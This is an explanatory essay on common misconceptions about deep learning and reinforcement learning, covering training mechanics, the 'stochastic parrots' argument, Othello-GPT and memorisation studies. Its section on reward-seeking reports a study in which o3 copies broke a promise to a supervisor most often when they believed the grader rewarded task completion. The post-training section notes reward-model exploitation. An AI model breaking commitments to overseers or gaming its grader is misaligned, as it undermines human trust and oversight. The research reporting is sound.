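# Common misunderstandings of deep learning and deep reinforcement learning that lead people to dismiss advanced AI

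## How neural networks are trained and used

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from data by adjusting the numbers inside a large neural network, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep reinforcement learning uses the same kind of network but learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more common. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained with both.

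Many people doubt that systems built this way could ever amount to general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They often base this doubt on a description of the technology. Some say that language models only predict the next word, that neural networks only memorise their examples and interpolate between them, that a trained model cannot learn anything new, or that small errors must multiply until any long output goes wrong. Others say that the models cannot reason, that a mathematical proof rules out learning human-level intelligence from data, that a model cannot surpass the people whose text it learned from, that deep reinforcement learning works only in games, or that reinforcement learning adds no ability the model lacked before. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) calls such ideas folk theories, meaning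 informal pictures that mistake one real feature of a technology for an account of the whole. Lin finds them among researchers as well as lay users, and also among enthusiasts, who take fluent text as evidence of a mind.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A toy network might compute y = w × x, with a single weight w, while a large language model has billions of weights. The weights start at random values and training changes them; nobody sets them by hand.

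Training needs a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. Suppose the toy network starts with w = 1, and an example in the data pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The network outputs 2. With squared error as the loss, that costs (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, here −16, which means that a small increase in w would bring the loss down. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

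w ← w − η × (slope of the loss)

The factor η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the output from 2 to 3.6, and the loss from 16 to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3. In a large network, the same calculation gives a slope for each of the billions of weights at once.

Developers reduce the loss on the training examples to achieve generalisation, which is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. They test for it with examples they have held back from training.

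The loss measures how wrong an output is but doesn't specify how to get it right. Any arrangement of weights that lowers the loss will do. So the training objective, which is the quantity that training lowers (or raises, if it is a reward), is different from the mechanism the network learns. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that engineers completely know the hardware, algorithm and objective of these systems, but still fail to predict many of their abilities from that knowledge.

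### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a list of numbers called a vector, which successive layers adjust based on the preceding tokens. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came up earlier. Finally, the network scores each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

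Suppose the training text reads "She poured the milk into the bowl", and a model with a vocabulary of four tokens has seen everything up to the last word. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model gave "bowl" a probability of 0.20, so the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A probability of one would give a loss of zero. Following the slopes of this loss, training pushes the actual token's score up by one minus its probability, and every other token's score down by that token's probability.

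| Candidate | Probability before | Push on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| bowl (the actual next token) | 0.200 | +0.80 | 0.449 |
| cup | 0.500 | −0.50 | 0.306 |
| glass | 0.250 | −0.25 | 0.197 |
| river | 0.050 | −0.05 | 0.048 |

After this one step, the loss is 0.80. The example is simplified, because real training cannot change the scores directly. It changes the weights that produce them, in much smaller steps, and the same weights are used for every other sentence in the data. Some other document will continue with "glass" and shift the weights the opposite way. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation follows in that context, so the model approximates a distribution over continuations. To produce text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

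### From base model to assistant

Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of text and produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Further training can make the model treat that text as a question to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, adds that the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush, and goes on to mention an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, replies that George W. Bush was president in 2006, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

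Older base models make the gap look wider. When a writer for the magazine The Argument gave GPT-2, a small early model, the prompt "who was the president in 1880", it continued with an invented president who resigned under fire. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses the result to show how little a pure text predictor resembles a current assistant, but concedes that some of the nonsense comes from GPT-2 being a very weak predictor.

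Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on requests followed by good responses. Markers separate the user's text from the assistant's, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe led to ChatGPT, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. Lin objects to the common picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top, because these updates change the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining.

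### Learning from reward

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates responses that somebody else supplied, from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own outputs and a score for each. Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The room's temperature is the situation, switching the heater on or off is the action, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. It starts random, and actions that led to more reward gradually become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. With a language model, the policy is the model, the situation is the prompt, and the action is a token or, in many set-ups, the whole response.

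One line describes the update that most of these methods share, the policy gradient:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the weights and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The term with ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better the action scored than the average. If a model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20 and only one of its four answers is the correct one, 77, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the weights would not change. Many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the model already solves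 some of the time, often between 20 and 80 per cent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, called the reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. Under the usual formula, if one response scores one point higher than another, there is a predicted 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer it. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They generally add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising hard for its scores will produce responses that score well because of its mistakes.

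Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs code against a set of tests. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, writes that instruction tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the automatic check as one reason reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, since training no longer had to depend on subjective preference labels alone. These systems write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. When asked for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek-R1 first produced notes on imagery, theme and rhyme. On hard problems, such notes can run to thousands of tokens.

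Checks of this kind exist mainly for mathematics and programming. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer approach in which another language model grades each response against a list of explicit criteria. The training then depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

Training methods vary, and companies publish few details. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) says only that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, went through pretraining and then "substantial post-training". According to public figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Reinforcement learning's share has grown a good deal since. People disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage. The Argument credits post-training with almost all of the intelligent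 behaviour that users see. Lambert has long held that the base model sets most of the potential and post-training draws it out, but now thinks this is probably truer of light post-training than of the heavy post-training that leading companies do.

### Whether a trained system seeks reward

Reward enters the update rule as a multiplier that determines how far, and in which direction, the weights move, and the system need not receive any reward once training ends. The update rule therefore doesn't justify the common claim that a system trained this way "wants" reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) illustrates this with a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever computation led the robot to do so, which may well concern rubbish and have nothing to do with buttons. Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient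 methods and noted that starting from a pretrained language model might make a difference.

A language model has read about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and others that it rewards honesty. The copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, the model broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewards honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The study's definition of reward-seeking is wider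 than what Turner argued against, because it also covers a model that pleases its grader for the sake of some other goal. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader rewards. Finding out whether a given system seeks reward takes experiments, because the answer cannot be inferred from the word "reward".

### The model in use

When a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed, and much of what the system does depends on the product built around the model. Lin distinguishes three places where such a system holds information. The weights hold a compressed, lossy trace of the training data. The context, the text the model is currently processing, is a working memory of limited size, and a model can learn a new task from examples in the context without any change to its weights (in-context learning). Outside the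 model, the product may store documents, user profiles and records of past conversations, and copy parts of them into the context when they seem relevant.

Models also use tools through the context. The model writes a line that the surrounding program recognises as a command, such as a web search or code to run, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the next input. The model is still predicting tokens at every step, but the loop as a whole can act on the world and respond to what happens. Tools can improve performance substantially. In one comparison that Lin cites, adding retrieved documents to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on factual questions by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent, relative to the same model without them. A statement that is true of the base model may therefore be false of the product that people use.

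### The form that the nine claims share

Each of the nine claims starts from a statement about the mechanism that is at least partly true and infers a limit on what the system can do. The inference needs a further premise, which is usually unstated. Keller and Eisenmann identify two such premises that they consider mistaken: that a simple training objective implies simple processing inside the network, and that a mental ability is either present at the human level or absent. Lin sorts misconceptions similarly, pairing what is true in each with the distinction it blurs.

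Each of the nine claims can be tested in the same way, by identifying what is true in it, stating the further premise needed to conclude that the limit exists, and checking whether that premise holds. For example, a language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. To conclude that it cannot quote a longer new document from beginning to end, we must also assume that it has no other way to receive the text. This assumption is correct for a single run of the network, so the limit is real there, but it is false for a product that can search the document and load it piece by piece. Rejecting the argument doesn't show that the product can quote the whole document reliably, which takes separate evidence.

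## The claim that language models only predict the next word

Because a language model writes one token at a time, many people conclude that it can only recombine phrases from its training text. The best-known name for this view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021).

### The stochastic parrots paper

Most of the paper is about the growing size of language models and their training data. In 2019 Google's BERT had 340 million weights and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. By early 2021 the largest model, Switch-C, had 1.57 trillion weights and learned from 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues asked what harm this growth did and to whom. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five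 tonnes a year. They also argued that text from the internet over-represents young people and rich countries, and that models pick up its prejudices. They advised developers to collect only as much data as they could document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains its parrot comparison late in the paper, in a discussion of why people find meaning in machine-written text. Readers automatically imagine a writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". The practical concern was that fluent text would circulate with nobody accountable for it. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning"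 into "attack them".

Bender and colleagues write that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, and could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They infer what is inside the network from a fact about its training data. As evidence, they cite tests on which models scored well by exploiting accidental cues. BERT, for example, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that single words no longer gave the answer away. They relied on an earlier paper for the theory behind their inference.

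### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. This is written M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Because text contains only the expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can teach a system the relation.

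"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus cannot give any useful advice.

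Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum.

The story combines two conclusions. The first, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, is hard to dispute. The second, that it could not write a useful reply, needs a further premise about how prediction works. Bender and Koller supply one when they answer the objection that a very large amount of text might be enough. They reply that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a predictor that has learned how to add doesn't need to memorise sums. Keller and Eisenmann report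 that GPT-3, the next model in the series, could already solve written mathematics problems like those in school exams.

Bender and Koller also exempted systems whose training data goes beyond form, such as photographs paired with text, or reading tests with labelled answers. People who use their argument often forget this exemption. Bender and Koller conceded that a collection of Java programs might teach some meaning if it included unit tests, which state what code should return for a given input, though they thought developers would have to build in the ability to recognise such tests. Developers now train many leading models on images and automatically checked answers, so the argument does not apply to those models as it stands.

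### How the phrase became a verdict on ability

The "stochastic parrots" paper was in the news before it was published. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. The phrase "stochastic parrots" then spread well beyond the paper's subject. In 2023 the ethicist David Leslie described language models as stitching symbols together according to how likely they are to occur together, and concluded that they "lack the basic capacities for intersubjectivity, semantics and ontology". A 2025 book by Bender and Hanna, quoted in the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, calls language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete".

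Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the parrot metaphor suited early models but no longer fits models trained to work through problems in steps, because these use their own intermediate text to find and correct errors. Bender and colleagues wrote their paper to warn people about risks, but Kempt and Lavie think someone who pictures a parrot may underestimate what a system can do, and so be more exposed to its risks and see less need to regulate it.

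### A simple objective can produce a complicated mechanism

The inference from "trained to predict the next token" to "can only do shallow things" assumes that a simple objective means simple processing, a premise Keller and Eisenmann reject. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this confuses levels of description. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when the prediction is wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child has still learned to add.

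Alexander describes the same levels for a language model, with the company's choices in place of evolution and next-token prediction in place of sensory prediction. The level below these is whatever training has built in the weights, and we can only find out what that is by examining them.

His example comes from Anthropic researchers, who studied how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The model has to count the characters already on the line and compare that count with the usual line length. It does this by a method that nobody designed. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and makes the comparison by rotating one such curve against another.

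The argument shows that one cannot infer how a model works from the objective it was trained on. It gives no reason to think that the model's mechanism resembles human thought, and Alexander himself calls the parallel with the brain close but inexact. Predictive coding is only one theory of how brains learn, but the argument does not depend on it, since the example of evolution makes the same point.

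### Why a table of sequences could not do the job

Early language models really did work by counting sequences. An n-gram model stores how often each word has followed a short run of earlier words, usually five or fewer. Bender and colleagues mention one that held 1.8 trillion such runs. A modern model could not work this way, as a short calculation shows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts of 20 tokens is

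50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ different runs of 20 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ sensible runs of that length, ten million times as many as the text could contain. A model therefore has to compute probabilities for contexts that it has never seen.

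N-gram models dealt with unseen contexts by falling back on shorter ones, so their text soon became incoherent. Borchmann (2025) points out in *Language Models Model Language* that they also treat each word as a separate symbol, so "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" have nothing in common in such a model. A neural network gives similar words similar vectors, so what it learns from one sentence carries over to the other.

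The calculation only rules out a lookup table. A crude rule based on just the last three tokens would also assign probabilities to all 10⁹⁴ contexts, but those probabilities would be poor.

A related argument is that language models are "just Markov chains". In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* replies that language models are not Markovian. That is true if the states are single tokens or short runs of them, but false in general. If a model reads at most K tokens, we can take the whole context as the state. The model picks the next token using only that context. The program then appends the token, dropping the oldest one if the window is full, and this gives the next state, so the process is formally a Markov chain.

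Calling a language model a Markov chain is also a very weak description, because it fits any program with finite memory and a random number generator, with the contents of the memory as the state. For example, a program that adds two numbers of up to ten digits could be a table of transitions with an entry for each of the 10²⁰ pairs of inputs, or a few lines of code that add digits and carry. Both describe the same behaviour, and we can't tell from the word "Markov" which one is inside the machine.

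### Othello-GPT

To look for a model of the world inside a language model, researchers need a case in which they know exactly what it would look like. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours across the board, which a list of past moves doesn't show directly.

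Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a disc can be placed. It started with random weights and no information about the rules or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Memorising games could not explain this, because the researchers also retrained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences it had never been given. Some of the test positions may have occurred in training, since different sequences can lead to the same position, but the network's input contains only the moves, not the position.

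The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from the numbers inside a network, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. Their best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent on a network with random weights, so the lower error came from what the network had learned in training.

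A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations partway through its calculation until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped. They then let the calculation continue and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the board with that disc flipped. If the network did not use this information, its predictions would fit the original board and get several moves wrong. In half of the 2,000 test cases, no legal game can reach the edited position.

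*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) repeats the edits with a much simpler method, adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. It also tests erasing discs from the board.

| Edit to the internal board | Wrong moves per position, no edit | Wrong moves per position, after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
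| Li and colleagues, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network evidently used its internal board to choose moves, even for positions that could not have occurred in training.

Nanda and colleagues' work also shows that a probe can fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Li and colleagues had first tried linear probes, the simplest kind, which were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. They concluded that the network stored the board in a more complicated form. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white", and accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to above 99. The network had stored the board in a simple form, from the point of view of the player about to move.

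Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board. This should not happen if the network always worked out the board first and then the legal moves. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, so the network was still using the board, but only as part of the mechanism.

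Othello-GPT learned from perfect records of a tiny world. Natural text describes a much larger world, with gaps and mistakes, and a chat model may not have an equally good internal model of medicine or geography. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) adopts an earlier definition of a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. A network can meet that standard for only some parts of a subject. Othello-GPT is still a counterexample to the claim that a system trained only to continue sequences cannot contain any model of what produced them.

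### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Full-sized language models are harder to study, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing how features influence one another as a model produces an output. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, the researchers found that a model writing a rhyming poem picks candidate rhyme words before starting the new line. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

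A model that outputs one token at a time can evidently prepare for tokens that come much later. Training encourages this because a line of verse that leads naturally to its rhyme is easier to continue than one that has to be made to rhyme at the last word.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar and colleagues developed simpler measures of such planning and applied them to models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as "king" and "ring". At the end of the first line, they added a vector to a model's activations to push it from one rhyme group towards another, then examined the text it produced several tokens later. If only the final word changes, the model may have just looked back at the altered first line when generating the rhyme. Planning is the better explanation if the words leading up to the rhyme also change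 to suit the new ending.

Tracing features takes a lot of manual labelling, many features make no sense to people, and the method works only for some kinds of prompt. Even when researchers find that a model holds some information, that information may not appear in the output. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used activations from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, a small model, to separate true from false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. They argue that a model may therefore give a wrong answer even when its earlier layers have distinguished true from false.

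### Invented languages

Another approach sets tasks where familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer, without looking inside the model. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base model Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning. They gave no examples of the languages and collected 50 outputs per model for each task.

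One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was asked for an ordinary story, the median share of these pairs in its output was zero. When the prompt listed the pairs but still asked for ordinary English, the share was 0.2 per cent. When the prompt described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the share was 57 per cent. A system that only copied unusual strings from its prompt would have used the pairs about equally in the last two cases.

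In another set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside every verb. When the instructions required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, the verb pairs became less similar in all five set-ups, even though English strongly tends to put related words together.

The hardest task was translating into a code of digits and punctuation, which required combining about 17 rules. The prompt and the correct answer shared no characters. On a scale where 1 is a match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the answer key and occasionally got it exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. A search of eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers found only one of them, in unrelated text.

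The tests make it hard to argue that all of these models only reuse surface patterns. They are weaker evidence about next-token prediction alone, because Llama, the only base model, gave the weakest results. In the story task, its output in the "new language" was not reliably distinguishable from its output after merely seeing the letter pairs. Some of what the other models did may therefore come from post-training. Familiar patterns also had some influence, as every model used the rare pairs slightly more after merely seeing them listed. The researchers looked only at outputs, so they cannot tell whether a model that failed had not grasped a rule or could not carry it out.

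### Reference to the world

None of these results shows that language models grasp meaning as Bender and Koller define it. Othello-GPT recovered the board from the moves alone, but nothing in its training connected the tokens with physical discs. The same sequences could have described lights on a control panel, so a model can learn the structure of a world from text without learning which world the text describes.

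Borchmann answers that most meaning is structure. Drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he argues that using the word "justice" correctly requires mastering its relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. On this view, only a few basic words have to be taken as given, like axioms in mathematics. But the objection still applies to those few words. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

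The practical effect of the missing link is easier to study. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that the character would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to infer that the character would know it held popcorn. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated what a transparent bag implies. The models could keep track of the character's belief, but did not reliably infer what someone can see through clear plastic. These results fit better with the view that learning from text alone leaves gaps in a model's picture of the physical world than with the view that the model has no such picture.

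### Seven versions of the claim

People who call language models parrots may mean different things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven versions of the claim and objects that critics who lose the argument on one can move to another without saying so. The last column of the table below gives the evidence that could count for or against each version.

| Version | What it asserts | What could test it |
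|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only stores how often tokens follow one another | Probes and edits, as with Othello-GPT |
| Optimisation artefact | Its skill is a brittle surface pattern | Performance on unfamiliar problems |
| Unreasoning | It has the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Studies of the mechanism, once someone names the process required |
| Frozen | It cannot revise what it believes | Learning from the prompt or from further training |
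| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Behaviour over long tasks, if any behaviour would count |
| Social normative | It cannot answer for what it says | No test of ability |
| Spiritual | It lacks consciousness, a soul or some other non-computational ingredient | No test of ability |

The social version deserves to be taken seriously. Some philosophers hold that reasoning is partly a social practice, in which people give reasons and can be held to them. On that view, a system could prove every theorem it was given and still not count as a reasoner. The 2021 paper's concern about accountability would also remain, since even a flawless translation system can't be held accountable for an arrest. But neither this version nor the spiritual one implies that a model will fail at any particular task, so someone could accept both and still expect general AI soon.

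The Markovian version, in its usual sense of a table of counts, is false. The essay answers the brittleness version by citing expert-level work in contest and research mathematics. That work is strong evidence against a general limit of this kind, but it does not rule out particular weaknesses, like those in the code-translation task.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends a falsifiable form of the claim that language models don't reason, which makes it more useful than the slogan. He accepts that networks have rich internal representations, but thinks they lack the explicit variables and rules needed to apply a principle consistently to new cases. He once estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that current approaches would fail to reach general AI. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't settle the dispute, because a network can represent a situation accurately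 and still apply rules to it unreliably.

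## The claim that neural networks only memorise and interpolate

A critic can accept that networks hold rich internal representations and still think they only store and blend their training examples. In *Deep Learning*, a late-2017 appraisal, Marcus divides generalisation into interpolation between known examples and extrapolation beyond them. He argues that networks generalise well when they have a lot of data and the test cases resemble it. He cites a reading test on which the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent when researchers inserted distracting sentences into the passages. He concludes that deep learning alone will not reach general AI, by which he means human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems.

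The popular version is blunter: the network has simply memorised the answers. A 2016 experiment seems at first to support this.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, first trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship, and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The new labels had no connection to the pictures, so a network could only get them right by memorising each one.

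| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: accuracy on new images | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
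| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The networks also fitted random labels attached to pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.

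A label chosen at random from ten carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information, so a network that has learned all 50,000 random labels must store about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to produce any set of labels for n images of d numbers each. Their construction places the images along a line, with a threshold just before each one, and gives every threshold a unit that responds only to images beyond it. The first image activates one unit, whose weight sets the right output. The second image activates that unit and one more, whose weight corrects the output for the second image without changing the first, and so on for the rest. For CIFAR-10 this takes 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 weights, and every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

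Networks can memorise on a large scale, but the true-label columns show that they also generalise to new images. A table of memorised photographs has no entry for a new one, so it could do no better than chance, whereas the small Inception network classified 85.75 per cent of new images correctly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong ones and still learned the remaining pattern, though errors on new images rose steadily as the share of wrong labels grew.

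A program could also score well on new images by memorising, if it stored every example and gave each new image the label of the most similar one. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) examined how networks treat individual examples. If a network memorised each example separately, no example should be easier to learn than another. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real images, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. On noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Adding more examples also slowed training much more on noise than on real data. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. They tested small image classifiers, and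 they defined memorisation only as whatever a network does when it trains on noise.

### Why the result upset the theory

The older explanation of generalisation comes from statistical learning theory. Suppose a learning method can produce only a limited range of functions. Given enough data, it is then very likely that every function h in the range satisfies

|true error of h − training error of h| ≤ ε

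The true error is how often h gets new cases wrong. The margin ε shrinks with more data and widens with the capacity of the range, meaning how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data. When capacity is low, a good training score is hard to get by luck.

Networks with more weights than examples looked far too flexible for any guarantee that their training error would be within a small ε of their true error. One reply was that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the experiment with random labels ruled out this reply. The same network, trained by the same procedure on random labels, reached a training error of zero and a true error of 90 per cent. An ε that covers both random and real labels must therefore be at least 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing about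 photographs with real labels.

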